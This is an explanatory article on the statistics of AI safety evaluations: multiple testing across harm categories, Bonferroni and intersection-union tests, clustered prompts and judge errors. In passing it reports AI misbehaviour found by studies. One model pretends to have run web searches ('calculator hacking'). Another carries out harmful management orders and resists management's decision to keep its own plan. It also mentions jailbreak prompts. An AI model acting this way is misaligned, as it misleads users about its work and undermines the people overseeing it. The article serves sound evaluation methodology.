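# Testing whether an AI model is unsafe in at least one harm category

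## Why many harm categories create a statistical problem

A safety evaluation of an AI model measures how often the model produces harmful output when people ask for it. Evaluators send the model prompts written to invite harmful answers and count the answers that break a written policy. The harms range from instructions for weapons to encouragement of self-harm, so evaluators usually sort the prompts into harm categories and score each category separately. A developer or regulator making a decision about the model may then want to know whether it is too unsafe in any category. Each score comes from a limited sample of prompts, so this is a statistical question, and it gets harder as the number of categories grows.

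Statisticians have long studied questions like this, which they call multiple testing problems. Evaluators have borrowed some of their methods, mostly to compare models with one another. No published safety evaluation appears to test whether a model exceeds a tolerated unsafe rate in at least one harm category, so applying the methods to that question would be new.

### From prompts to a table of rates

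AILuminate, a benchmark from the nonprofit association MLCommons, is an example of a multi-category evaluation. Its first full version, described in *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025), has twelve categories. Five concern physical harm: suicide and self-harm, violent crimes, sex-related crimes, the sexual exploitation of children, and indiscriminate weapons such as nerve gas. Another five cover hate, defamation, nonviolent crimes, and violations of privacy or of intellectual property. The last two, sexual content and specialized advice on elections, money, health or law, are harmful only in some contexts. The official test contains 1,000 confidential prompts for each category, 12,000 in all. Some prompts request harmful content outright, while others add a simple pretext, such as a claim to be a safety researcher. The model answers each prompt once, with no follow-up.

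A judge then labels each response as violating the policy or not. Having people label every response would be slow and hard to repeat, so the judge in AILuminate is a group of language models that give a combined verdict, and people check a small share of the labels. A category's score is the percentage of responses labelled as violating. This score estimates the unsafe rate, which is the long-run share of the model's responses that would be unsafe if evaluators kept drawing new prompts of the same kind.

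AILuminate turns these percentages into five grades. Every grade except the top one depends on a comparison with a reference score. MLCommons sets this score by taking the two best-scoring models among those with fairly open weights and fewer than 15 billion parameters, and using the worse of their scores.

| Grade | Share of unsafe responses |
|---|---|
| Excellent | at most 0.1% |
| Very Good | at most half the reference score |
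| Good | between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference score |
| Fair | from 1.5 to just under 3 times the reference score |
| Poor | 3 times the reference score or more |

Every model receives a grade for each category and one overall grade, which pools all 12,000 responses. Ghosh and colleagues intend the overall grade to help non-specialists make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy or release a system. But pooling can hide a bad category. If a model gives 100 unsafe responses to the weapons prompts and none to any others, 10% of its weapons responses are unsafe, but only 0.83% of all its responses are.

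The category figures also have weaknesses. Ghosh and colleagues regard mistakes by the judge as the largest source of error they have observed. They designed the judge to miss as few unsafe responses as possible, so it labels many safe responses unsafe, and the resulting error band can span more than one grade. AILuminate also files each unsafe response under the category of its prompt. If a defamation prompt produces a response that helps with fraud but contains no defamation, the response still counts against defamation. MLCommons has since extended AILuminate to other languages and drafted a version with jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to get around a model's safeguards, keeping the same twelve categories.

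Other evaluators report their results in different formats. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists a separate failure rate for each hazard. In November 2026, its entry for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon showed 5.7% for chemical misuse, 6.2% for biological misuse and 8.0% for cheating on ordinary tasks. The index in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) instead combines five evaluations into one score, which also gives credit for answering harmless requests. Even when two reports use the same category name, their rates may not be comparable, because each unsafe rate depends on how the evaluation defines and tests the category. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) examines five benchmarks that all take their categories from major providers' usage policies but differ in their prompts, judges, scoring rules and thresholds.

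### Hypotheses and errors

Suppose an evaluation has 12 harm categories with 500 prompts in each, and the highest unsafe rate the evaluator tolerates, called the limit, is 1% in every category. The prompts are independent, meaning that once the model's unsafe rate is known, the outcome on one prompt doesn't help predict the outcome on another. A model exactly at the limit gives an average of five unsafe responses per category, but the count will often be three or eight by chance.

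A null hypothesis is the claim that a test is designed to refute. Each category has a category null, which is the claim that its unsafe rate is at most 1%. The global null is the claim that all twelve category nulls are true, so a single category above 1% makes it false.

Evidence against a null is measured by a p-value. *Multiple Testing* (Hemerik, 2026) defines a p-value as valid if, when the null is true, it falls at or below any chosen level *a* with probability at most *a*. An evaluator working at level 0.05 rejects the null when the p-value is 0.05 or less. A larger p-value is inconclusive. It does not show that the category is within the limit, since a small sample can easily fail to expose a high rate.

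An evaluator can make two kinds of error. The first is rejecting a true null, which means reporting an excess that does not exist. The probability of this error is the false alarm rate, or type I error rate, and the p-value's guarantee keeps it at or below 0.05 for a single test. The second is failing to reject a false null, which means missing a real excess. Power is the probability of detecting a real excess. It rises with the number of prompts and with the distance between the true unsafe rate and the limit, so a test is far more likely to detect an excess in a category with a true unsafe rate of 5% than in one with a rate of 1.3%.

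### How false alarms accumulate

The guarantee covers one test at a time. Suppose an evaluator tests 20 category nulls at level 0.1, that all 20 are true, and that the p-values are independent. Each test then has a 0.9 probability of passing without a false alarm. The probability that all 20 do so is 0.9 multiplied by itself 20 times, about 0.12. At least one false alarm therefore occurs with probability

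1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88,

and the expected number of false alarms is two. A stricter level of 0.05 lowers the probability only to 1 − 0.95²⁰, about 64%. In general, *m* independent tests of true nulls at level *a* produce at least one false alarm with probability 1 − (1 − *a*)^*m*. For the 12 categories above, at level 0.05, the result is 46%. An evaluator who calls a model unsafe whenever any one of the twelve p-values reaches 0.05 would wrongly condemn a tolerable model almost every second time.

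These figures describe the worst case for independent tests, in which each test's false alarm rate equals its level. This requires a model right at the limit in every category; a model with an unsafe rate of 0.2% everywhere would set off far fewer alarms. Dependence among the categories also changes the figures. The probability of at least one false alarm would stay at 5%, as with a single test, if all twelve p-values always rose and fell together, and would reach 60% if the false alarms never coincided. Evaluators usually don't know in advance which of these patterns their evaluation resembles.

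The problem remains when a report leaves out the tests. Suppose a reader looks at a plain table of percentages and worries about any category above 1%. With 500 prompts per category, that means six or more unsafe responses. A category whose true rate is exactly 1% has about a 38% chance of reaching six, by the binomial formula for counts of independent events. With twelve such categories, the chance that at least one does is 99.7%. Many readers see only percentages like these. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% rely mainly or solely on the share of responses that pass or fail. The benchmarks typically give that share as a single number without a confidence interval, the range of true rates that would fit the data. Although 94% acknowledge uncertainty, they usually do so in a disclaimer.

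The probability of wrongly rejecting at least one category null is called the family-wise error rate, where the family is the set of tests that the evaluator considers together. The simplest way to control this rate is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 12 categories and a 5% level, the evaluator rejects a category null only if its p-value is at or below 0.05/12, or about 0.0042. The probability that at least one of several events occurs is never larger than the sum of their probabilities, so the correction keeps the family-wise error rate at or below 5% however the tests depend on one another. The stricter threshold also reduces power, so the evaluator may miss a moderate excess that the 0.05 threshold would have detected.

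The false discovery rate is a more lenient target. It is the expected share of rejections that are wrong, with the share counted as zero when there are no rejections. Suppose an evaluator reports five categories above the limit and is wrong about one. Under the family-wise criterion, the whole report counts as an error, while the share of false discoveries is one in five. A research team listing categories to investigate further may accept a few wrong entries, but a regulator about to block a release because of one named category probably would not. The false discovery rate equals the family-wise error rate when the global null is true, because every rejection is then wrong and the share is 100% whenever there is any rejection.

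### Corrections in published evaluations

Safety researchers who correct for multiple tests choose different families of tests and different methods. *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (Hu, Wei and Atluri, 2026) studies how the severity of harm changes between a prompt and the response in four categories: sexual content, self-harm, hate and violence. In one part of the study, six models answered the same 600 public prompts. The researchers compared the models in pairs with McNemar's test, which uses only the prompts on which two models differ, and applied Holm's correction across the comparisons. Holm's method sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with the significance level divided by the number of tests, the next with the level divided by one fewer, and so on until a p-value exceeds its threshold. It controls the family-wise error rate however the tests depend on one another, and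 it rejects everything that Bonferroni rejects and sometimes more.

The correction affected what Hu and colleagues could conclude. Grok-4 had a higher rate of harmful responses than each of the other five models, with adjusted p-values of 0.0046 or less. It also gave responses more severe than the prompt in 9.7% of cases, against 7.8% for DeepSeek-V3.1, but the adjusted p-value for that difference was 0.099, and they left it unresolved.

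The same researchers used a Bonferroni correction to compare categories. In a separate set of 1,250 human-labeled prompts and responses, 24.9% of the prompts with harmful sexual content drew a response that was harmful in the same way, compared with 7.3% to 11.3% for the other three categories. The researchers widened the confidence intervals for the differences between sexual content and each of the other categories so that all three would hold together with at least 95% confidence. Each interval stayed above zero, though the one for self-harm began at only 2.8 percentage points.

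Choosing which tests belong to a family takes judgement, and a researcher who has already seen the results can choose a family in which a favoured finding survives. *SafeStart* (2026), a study of models that run with some of their components switched off to save computing, applied Holm's correction to a family of tests covering each combination of model and way of framing a harmful request. The researchers chose this family only after the first two models had run, so they took the sensible precaution of also reporting the result for the five later models alone, a family of 15 tests.

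In *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models*, Contreras (2026) used a commercial tool from his own company, Aymara, to test 20 models in ten harm domains. He started with 25 prompts per domain and discarded those that the automated judge had scored inconsistently. He then applied Tukey's method, which adjusts for all pairwise comparisons among a set of averages. On average, the models gave safe responses to 95.7% of the misinformation prompts but only 24.3% of those on privacy and impersonation. Results on privacy and impersonation were significantly worse than in all but two of the other domains.

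A test for any difference among the 20 models was significant (p = 0.04), but no single pair differed significantly after Tukey's correction. Contreras attributes this to the small sample of ten domain scores per model. The design probably contributed too, because his comparison of models treats the large gaps between domains as noise, which makes differences between models hard to detect. The two findings are compatible. Hemerik notes that evidence can be strong enough to reject a global null even when no individual null can be rejected, because several weak signals may add up to a clear one.

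These studies compare models, conditions or categories. None sets a fixed limit for every category and tests whether one model exceeds it in any of them. In some of the studies, the samples would be too small for such a test, since a model with a true unsafe rate of 1% has a 78% chance of giving no unsafe responses to 25 prompts. The test becomes feasible with 12 categories, 500 prompts in each, a limit of 1% and a significance level of 0.05. The family then consists of 12 null hypotheses, each stating that the unsafe rate in one category is at or below the limit. A global test, such as the Simes test, determines whether the data are strong enough to reject the claim that all 12 are true. Rejecting that claim does not identify which category is over the limit.

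## Choosing the claim: unsafe somewhere or safe everywhere

Rejecting the global null supports the claim that the model exceeds the limit in at least one category, but a developer preparing a release usually wants to claim that the model is below the limit in every category. These claims need different tests because a test can support a claim only by rejecting its opposite. To show that a model is unsafe somewhere, the evaluator assumes that all twelve categories are within the limit and checks whether the model gave too many unsafe responses for that assumption to be plausible. To show that it is safe everywhere, the evaluator assumes that at least one category is at or above the limit and checks whether the model gave too few.

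The assumption stands until the data refute it, so whoever disputes it must supply the evidence. Under the global null, that is whoever says the model is unsafe, and a small evaluation favours the developer because it may not produce enough evidence to refute the assumption. Under the opposite assumption, the developer must show that the model is safe, and a small evaluation makes that harder. An evaluation can also test an intermediate claim, such as that at least three categories exceed the limit.

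### What a failure to reject means

In the evaluation with 12 categories, 500 prompts per category and a 1% limit, a category exactly at the limit produces 12 or more unsafe responses with probability 0.0052 and 13 or more with probability 0.0019. The Bonferroni threshold is 0.0042, so the evaluator rejects the global null when any category produces at least 13 unsafe responses.

Suppose the model's true unsafe rate is 2% in one category, twice the limit, and zero in the others. The bad category gives ten unsafe responses on average and reaches 13 in only about one run in five. In the other runs, the evaluator finds no significant excess. Even at a true rate of 3%, the test misses the excess in roughly a quarter of runs.

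If people read a failure to reject as a sign of safety, a developer has a reason to collect less data. With 25 prompts per category, the Bonferroni cutoff falls to three unsafe responses, and a category with a true unsafe-response rate of 5% reaches it in only 13% of runs.

An upper confidence limit is harder to misread. The one-sided 95% upper limit is the highest true rate of unsafe responses that would still produce a count as low as the observed one at least 5% of the time. For 25 prompts with no unsafe responses, it is 11%. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), which proposes a protocol for AI evaluation, uses an upper limit rather than a count of zero as its test of safety. Its evaluator raised no false signal on any of 20 components, which gives an upper limit of 13.9%. This passed because the researchers had set a tolerance of 20% in advance, but it would have failed with a tolerance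 of 10%.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that an evaluator needs safe responses to all of 299 prompts to certify a harm rate below 1% while keeping the chance of a false certificate below 5%. The same formula gives 2,995 prompts for a limit of 0.1%. Kaur nevertheless rejects the view that safety benchmarks are nearly worthless. On a benchmark of 520 prompts, a clean result is about 14 times as probable from a model with a harm rate of 0.5% as from one with a rate of 1%, which is substantial evidence. But when the two rates are 0.05% and 0.1%, a clean result is only 1.3 times as probable from the safer model, so a benchmark of this size provides very little evidence about rare harms.

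### Requiring a pass in every category

The standard test for the claim "safe everywhere" comes from quality control. *Multiparameter Hypothesis Testing and Acceptance Sampling* (Berger, 1980; published in *Technometrics* in 1982) uses the example of upholstery fabric. An American industry standard set nine requirements for the fabric, covering strength, shrinkage, colour and fire resistance, and a fabric that fails any one of them is unacceptable. Berger's null hypothesis is that at least one property misses its standard. The buyer tests each property separately at the full significance level and accepts the fabric only if it passes every test. Berger noted that this procedure is simple, and had not found it in the literature on hypothesis testing or quality control.

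Statisticians call a test of whether a model is safe in every harm category an intersection-union test. The null hypothesis is a union because it is true if the model is unsafe in any one category, while the claim the buyer hopes to establish is an intersection because the model must be safe in all of them. A test of the global null has the opposite form, called a union-intersection test, which *Familial inference* (2022) traces back to 1953.

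Berger's test applies directly to harm categories. The null hypothesis is that at least one category has an unsafe response rate of 1% or more. The evaluator computes a p-value for each category, which is small when unsafe responses are surprisingly rare, and the model passes if the largest of the twelve p-values is at most 0.05. With 500 prompts, a category with no unsafe responses has a p-value of 0.007, one unsafe response gives 0.040, and two give 0.123. The model therefore passes only if every category has at most one unsafe response.

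| | Unsafe somewhere | Safe everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| Null hypothesis | every category is at or below 1% | some category is at or above 1% |
| Level for each category | 0.05/12 (Bonferroni) | 0.05 |
| Deciding p-value | the smallest | the largest |
| Unsafe responses needed, out of 500 | 13 or more in at least one category | 0 or 1 in every category |

If a model's highest count is between 2 and 12, these two tests support neither claim. An evaluator can run both at level 0.05 without a further correction, because only one of the two claims can be false unless the model's highest rate is exactly 1%.

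The evaluator can run all twelve tests at the full 5% level without correction. Suppose the model is at or above the limit in one category, say self-harm. The evaluator wrongly declares the model safe only if all twelve categories pass, including self-harm. Self-harm passes with probability at most 5%, so the false declaration can't be more probable than that. The two-line proof in *On the Confidence Intervals in Bioequivalence Studies* (2023) uses only the fact that several events together are never more probable than any one of them. Under the global null, by contrast, each additional category is another opportunity for a false alarm. *p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates in the Error Statistical Approach* (2026) likewise explains that a researcher who needs every test to succeed has only one opportunity to reject the union null wrongly.

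The argument doesn't assume anything about how the categories depend on one another. Berger considered this a practical advantage, because a realistic joint model of nine fabric properties would be very hard to build, while testing each one separately is easy. The same is true of harm categories, whose rates of unsafe responses may rise and fall together for reasons the evaluator doesn't know.

### The cost of the stricter claim

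The test's actual error rate is usually below its nominal 5%. *Power Under Multiplicity Project (PUMP)* (2021) describes two independent tests with both nulls true, where the probability of wrongly rejecting both is the square of the significance level. In the safety evaluation, a model at exactly 1% in two categories would pass both in about 0.16% of runs. The error rate comes close to 5% only in the case Berger identified as the worst, where one category just fails and all the others are excellent. Such a model passes in 4.0% of runs.

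Requiring a model to pass in every category also makes good models more likely to fail. A model with a true unsafe rate of 0.1% in all twelve categories, a tenth of the limit, has a 91% chance of passing each one. If the categories are independent, its chance of passing all twelve is only 32%. That chance rises to 72% at a rate of 0.05% and to 95% at about 0.02%.

Relaxing the level for each category is one way to help good models pass, and the paper on p-hacking notes that researchers may do this to offset the test's low power. At a level of 0.13, each category could have two unsafe responses and still pass, and the model at 0.1% would pass 84% of the time. But a model exactly at the limit in one category and never unsafe in the others would then pass 12% of the time instead of 4%. Safety evaluations exist largely to catch models like that, so relaxing the level seems a poor trade unless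 the evaluator has good reason to think that a model that is unsafe in one category is always unsafe in others too.

A cleverer test is unlikely to help much either. Berger cites a 1952 theorem by Erich Lehmann which implies that, under somewhat restrictive conditions, this test is at least as powerful as any other test in which a product that passes would also pass with better measurements. The theorem assumes continuous measurements, so it does not strictly apply to counts of unsafe responses, but it suggests that the evaluator should add prompts before looking for another method. With 1,000 prompts per category, as in AILuminate, a model can pass with up to four unsafe responses in each category. The model at 0.1% then passes about 96% of the time, and the chance of passing a model with a category at the limit stays below 5%.

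*Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) describes Spotify's rule for deciding whether to release a change to its app. At least one success metric, such as minutes of music played, has to improve, and no guardrail metric, such as minutes of podcasts played, can fall by more than a set margin. Spotify divides the significance level among the success metrics but tests each guardrail at the full level. It has to plan for more power on each guardrail because a good change can fail at any of them. By the same reasoning, an evaluator who wants a good model to pass all twelve categories at least 80% of the time should aim for a failure probability of no more than 20%/12, or 1.7%, in each. With 500 prompts per category, a model that responds unsafely to 0.1% of prompts has a 9% chance of failing each category, which is above that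 limit.

*SafeStart* tests a remedy for the safety loss that occurs when a model runs with some components switched off. On each of three models, the remedy had to keep the increase in unsafe responses over the original model below 3 percentage points, tested at a one-sided level of 0.05 without correction. The paper applies Holm's correction across the three models only to the separate question of whether switching off components changed the number of unsafe responses. The uncorrected level is appropriate for claiming that the remedy works on all three models. Claiming that it works on whichever models happened to pass would require a correction.

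Drug regulators make the same distinction between trials that must show an effect on every main outcome and trials that need to show an effect on only one. When one is enough, *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022), guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), recommends a correction for testing several outcomes. An earlier FDA draft lists trials that need every outcome among the cases that require no statistical adjustment. In drug trials, the correction protects patients from false claims of benefit. In a test for "unsafe somewhere", it protects the developer from a false finding that its model is unsafe, but leaves the public exposed to unsafe categories that the test misses.

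### Both claims in one study

Researchers sometimes want to test both kinds of claim on the same data. *Protocol for an Observational Study on the Effects of Giving Births* (Roy, Bogomolov and colleagues, 2022) describes a planned study of women who graduated from high school in Wisconsin in 1957. The researchers wanted to know how giving birth after an unintended pregnancy affected 18 outcomes later in life, including depression, alcohol use and income. They split the women into Catholics and non-Catholics, reasoning that the two groups often had unintended pregnancies for different reasons. If both groups showed the same effect, a single hidden bias would be a less plausible explanation.

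The protocol sets out two null hypotheses for each outcome. The global null is that the pregnancy had no effect in either group, and rejecting it shows an effect in at least one. The researchers planned to test it by combining the p-values from the two groups. The union null is that at least one group had no effect, and the researchers would reject it only if each group separately showed an effect and both effects were in the same direction. Both analyses still correct for testing 18 outcomes, because each outcome leads to its own claim.

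The results show how much easier the first claim is to support. In *Exploration, Confirmation, and Replication in the Same Observational Study* (2025), Roy, Bogomolov and colleagues had two teams each explore one group's data and plan the tests for the other. Women with an unwanted pregnancy had higher depression scores, lower self-acceptance, more divorces or separations, and more children from further unwanted pregnancies. For each of these four effects, the researchers rejected the global null, which is evidence of the effect in at least one group, but they could not show the effect in both.

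All four findings came from the non-Catholic women. The plan for the Catholic women stopped after its first test, on a lack of positive feelings, before reaching the overall depression score. But the team that explored the Catholic data had also found higher depression scores, with a p-value of 0.017. The study could not confirm an effect on Catholic women, but it gives little reason to believe they were unaffected.

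The Wisconsin nulls are also sharp nulls, which state that the pregnancy changed no woman's outcome. *ATHOS* (Wang, 2026), a paper on testing treatment effects in overlapping groups of patients, warns that rejecting a sharp null shows only that the treatment changed somebody's outcome, not whether it did good or harm on average. If a treatment helps some patients and harms others to the same degree, its average effect is zero although the sharp null is false. Treating a rejection as evidence of an average effect can also raise the error rate. One common test repeatedly reshuffles which patients count as treated, and its guarantee is exact for sharp nulls. But in Wang's example with 50 overlapping groups and no average effect in any of them, the probability that this test falsely finds an average benefit in at least one group approaches 6.4% in large trials, against an intended 2.5%.

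In a safety evaluation, the counterpart of a sharp null would be the claim that the model never gives an unsafe response. One correctly labelled unsafe response refutes that claim but provides almost no evidence about whether the unsafe rate exceeds 1%. The category nulls avoid this problem because they specify a rate.

A category's rate is an average over prompts, so it can hide a kind of request the model handles badly, just as pooling can hide a bad category. A model could answer one kind of weapons request unsafely every time and stay within the limit, as long as that kind made up less than 1% of the weapons prompts.

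### OpenAI's test for unknown misbehaviour

OpenAI has tested a claim of the "safe everywhere" kind on real traffic. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, mainly studied whether a developer can forecast a new model's misbehaviour by having it answer messages from old conversations. They also preregistered the hypothesis that no new type of misaligned behaviour would occur in ChatGPT traffic from GPT-5.4 at a rate of about 0.003% or more. "New" meant outside the 20 categories of misbehaviour that OpenAI already tracked, so the hypothesis doesn't cover those.

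The null hypothesis was that at least one new type occurred at or above a threshold rate. The researchers sampled about 700,000 responses from a two-week period after the release. They would reject the null if an audit found no new type with ten or more occurrences. To set the threshold, they assumed that at most ten new types existed and divided the 5% error budget by ten. The threshold was then the lowest rate at which a type would have at most a 0.005 probability of occurring fewer than ten times in the sample, which was 0.00286%.

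The arithmetic is right. A type at that rate would occur 20 times on average in 700,000 responses. Counts of rare independent events closely follow a Poisson distribution, and a Poisson count with a mean of 20 is nine or less with probability 0.005.

The division by ten, however, was unnecessary for this hypothesis. Suppose some new type occurs at or above the threshold. The researchers reach the wrong conclusion only if every new type, including that one, appears fewer than ten times. If that type has at most a 5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times, the chance of a wrong conclusion is also at most 5%, however many new types there are. The intersection-union test uses this reasoning. Without the division, the expected count at the threshold needs to be only 15.7, which lowers the threshold to 0.0022%. Alternatively, OpenAI could have kept its threshold and sampled about 550,000 responses.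 It also would not have needed to assume that there were at most ten new types.

The stricter calculation also supports the claim that, with 95% probability, every new type at or above the threshold occurs at least ten times in the sample. This would matter if the audit had found one new type and OpenAI wanted to say that the audit had missed no others. For the hypothesis as registered, the division makes the test somewhat more cautious than necessary.

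The audit found no new type, so under the registered rule OpenAI could reject the null. That conclusion depends far more on another assumption, that the audit detects every new type that occurs ten or more times. Williams and colleagues' one piece of evidence for this is that their audit detected "calculator hacking" when applied retrospectively to a simulated deployment of GPT-5.1. In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. They call this evidence limited because it concerns a single, fairly common behaviour. Calculator hacking occurred in GPT-5.4's traffic at 35.2 per 100,000 responses, about twelve times the threshold for new types. If the audit missed one in five of the types that occurred ten or more times, a new type right at the threshold would have about a 20% chance of going undetected, and a larger sample would barely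 reduce that chance.

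## Getting a valid p-value for each category

A global test such as the Simes test combines one p-value per category, and its error guarantee depends on those p-values being valid. The right test for each category depends on whether the evaluator compares the model with a fixed limit, an earlier model that answered different prompts, or an earlier model that answered the same prompts.

### Choosing the test

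For a fixed limit, the evaluator uses the exact one-sided binomial test. Suppose *x* of the *n* responses in a category are unsafe and the limit is *L*. The p-value is the probability that a model exactly at the limit would give *x* or more unsafe responses:

p = Σ C(*n*, *k*) · *L*^*k* · (1 − *L*)^(*n* − *k*), summed over *k* = *x*, *x* + 1, …, *n*.

Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* responses out of *n*. The category null also includes rates below the limit. A lower rate makes a high count less likely, so the p-value is valid for those rates too.

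Many evaluators use a normal approximation instead of the exact sum. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) criticises this practice for evaluations with fewer than a few hundred data points. When unsafe responses are rare, the approximation is poor even with 500 data points. For 11 unsafe responses out of 500 and a 1% limit, the usual formula gives a p-value of 0.0035, about a quarter of the exact value of 0.0132.

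If nobody has set a limit, the evaluator can test whether a new model is worse than the one it replaces. The category null is that the new model's unsafe rate is no higher than the earlier model's. If the two models answered separate samples of prompts, Fisher's exact test applies. Given the total number of unsafe responses from both models, it gives the probability that at least as many as observed would come from the new model if the two rates were equal. Suppose each model answered 500 prompts and the new model gave 11 unsafe responses. The p-value is 0.028 if the earlier model gave 3, and 0.10 if it gave 5, the average for a model with a 1% unsafe rate. Eleven unsafe responses are stronger evidence against a fixed 1% limit than against an earlier model with 5 because the evaluator knows the limit exactly but can only estimate the earlier model's rate.

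If both models answered the same prompts, the evaluator should use McNemar's test, which counts only their disagreements. If the two models' failure rates are equal, each disagreement is as likely to go against one model as the other, like a coin toss. With the same counts of 11 and 3, if the new model also failed on the three prompts the earlier model failed on, there are eight disagreements, all against the new model, and the one-sided p-value is 1/2⁸, or 0.004. If the two models failed on entirely different prompts, there are 14 disagreements, 11 of them against the new model, and the p-value is 0.029, almost the same as the p-value from Fisher's test.

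Hu and colleagues could not use McNemar's test on their human-labelled data because GPT-4 had answered 289 prompts and GPT-5.1 had answered 961 different ones. They adjusted for the severity of the prompts before comparing the two models. Fisher's test does not adjust for severity, so if one model happens to receive harder prompts, the effect of those prompts can appear as a difference between the models.

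A comparison with an earlier model also supports only a relative claim. The new model may be no worse than the old one in any category while both give unsafe responses at rates far above 1%.

### Two worked cases

Two invented data sets, case A and case B, illustrate the binomial test. Each has 12 categories with 500 prompts per category, and the limit on the rate of unsafe responses is 1%. In case A, four categories have 11 unsafe responses each, and in case B, one category has 13. All other categories have two to five, and a model exactly at the limit would average five.

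| Unsafe responses out of 500 | p-value | Categories in case A | Categories in case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 0.0019 | 0 | 1 |
| 11 | 0.0132 | 4 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.56 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 0.74 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.96 | 2 | 2 |

Only the category with 13 unsafe responses has a p-value below the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0042. The four elevated categories in case A do not, though each would be significant at 0.05 if tested alone. Even so, the overall unsafe rate is higher in case A (1.2%) than in case B (0.88%).

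Both cases assume that the 500 responses in a category are independent and correctly labelled, and that the evaluator fixed the limit and the categories in advance. If any of this is false, the p-values may be too small. Combining them does not correct this, because combination rules use each p-value as it is.

### Repeated and related prompts

Evaluators often collect several responses to each prompt, but counting them all as independent trials in a binomial test can cause far too many false alarms. Suppose that 1% of the possible prompts in a category always draw an unsafe response and the rest never do, which puts the category exactly at the limit. An evaluator picks 50 prompts at random and collects ten responses to each, 500 in all. If the sample includes at least one of the unsafe prompts, at least ten responses are unsafe and the binomial p-value is 0.031 or less. The test therefore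 raises a false alarm in about 40% of evaluations, when it is supposed to do so in at most 5%. In 9% of evaluations, the sample includes two or more of these prompts and the p-value is below one in a million.

Real prompts are rarely so extreme. The usual measure of the problem is the design effect, which *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, gives as 1 + ρ(*n̄* − 1). Here *n̄* is the average number of responses per prompt and ρ is the correlation between responses to the same prompt. Dividing the total number of responses by the design effect gives the number of independent responses that would be equally informative. In the example above, ρ is 1 and the design effect is 10, so the 500 responses are only as informative as 50 independent ones.

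The loss can be even greater. In *A Virtuous AI Is an Existential Risk*, Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn (2026) trained models on different sets of written principles and tested them as email agents in ten fictional companies. In each company, managers ordered the agent to help with something harmful, such as launching a drug despite a warning about its safety. Each company was a single prompt, which every model answered 240 or 270 times. One model trained to act virtuously carried out the harmful order in 8.5% of its 2,460 responses.

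Of the model's 2,460 responses to the ten harmful orders, 209 (8.5%) were harmful. If the responses were independent, the standard error of that rate would be about 0.6 percentage points. But the model went along with the drug launch 48.3% of the time, which accounts for 116 of the 209 harmful responses, and with the other nine orders between 0% and 12.9% of the time. The spread among the ten rates implies a standard error of about 4.6 points and a design effect of about 65. The 2,460 responses therefore provide about as much evidence about harmful orders in general as 38 independent responses would.

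Del Pinal and colleagues handle this well. They treat responses as independent when they compare models on a single prompt, because the claim then concerns only that prompt. For the pooled comparison, they use one rate per prompt, which leaves ten units, because "ten prompts are not 2,460 independent observations". The virtuous model still differs clearly (p = 3.1 × 10⁻⁷) from one trained to be subordinate, which carried out 63.0% of the orders. Ten units are enough to detect a gap that large, but not to separate an unsafe rate of 1% from one of 3%.

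Prompts written from a shared template cause the same problem, even if the model answers each one only once. In another part of the study, each category has 48 prompts, which combine six workplace scenarios with eight goals for the agent. The researchers use the prompt as the unit of analysis, but prompts from the same scenario are not independent. In the category that tests whether an agent defends its own plan, the virtuous model resisted management's decision in 8.8% of responses in one scenario and 75.0% in another. The researchers compare models on identical prompts, which removes some of this variation, but testing one model against a fixed limit would not remove any of it. For that test, the six scenarios would be a safer unit of analysis than the 48 prompts.

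The cleanest solution is to write many separate prompts and collect one response to each. An evaluator who already has several responses per prompt can pick one at random, before looking at the labels, and apply the binomial test to those. This discards data but keeps the test exact, provided the prompts are independent. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) averages the responses to each prompt instead. For one measurement, the individual judgments on 670 responses had not been kept, so the paper calculates the confidence interval as though there were only 52 observations, one for each prompt.

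Other methods estimate the correlation from the data. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors, which allow for correlation within groups of related questions. *evalci* (2026), a software library, repeatedly resamples whole groups. These methods need many groups, so they are a poor choice for testing a 1% limit on a few dozen prompts. According to *GYROval*, tests at a nominal 5% level have a false alarm rate of 8% to 12% when there are 11 to 20 groups. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* finds that clustered standard errors give unreliable intervals in small evaluations.

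### Errors by the judge

Collecting more prompts does nothing about a judge that errs in one direction. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, relate the rate that a judge reports to the true unsafe rate:

reported rate = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × true rate.

The judge's false positive rate (FPR) is the share of safe responses it labels unsafe, and its true positive rate (TPR) is the share of unsafe responses it catches. With an FPR of 1%, a category with no unsafe responses has a reported rate of 1%, so it appears to be at the limit. If the judge also has a TPR of 90%, a category whose true rate is at the limit has a reported rate of 1.89%. The binomial test at level 0.05 then rejects the true null hypothesis in 47% of evaluations.

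Some judges make far more mistakes. Hu and colleagues checked GPT-5 against human labels on 1,250 responses in four categories, or 5,000 decisions. People found harm in 146 of them. GPT-5 missed 76 of these and wrongly reported harm in 233 of the other 4,854, often because it mistook educational or explanatory text for harmful content. At that false positive rate of 4.8%, a completely safe category with 500 responses would get about 24 unsafe labels and a p-value below one in a billion.

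When the judge misses unsafe responses, the reported rate falls, so the p-values for "unsafe somewhere" stay valid but the test loses power. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that caught only about a fifth of the defects in the work of AI agents handling transactions. A judge with that detection rate and no false positives would make a category with a true unsafe rate of 5% appear to be at the 1% limit.

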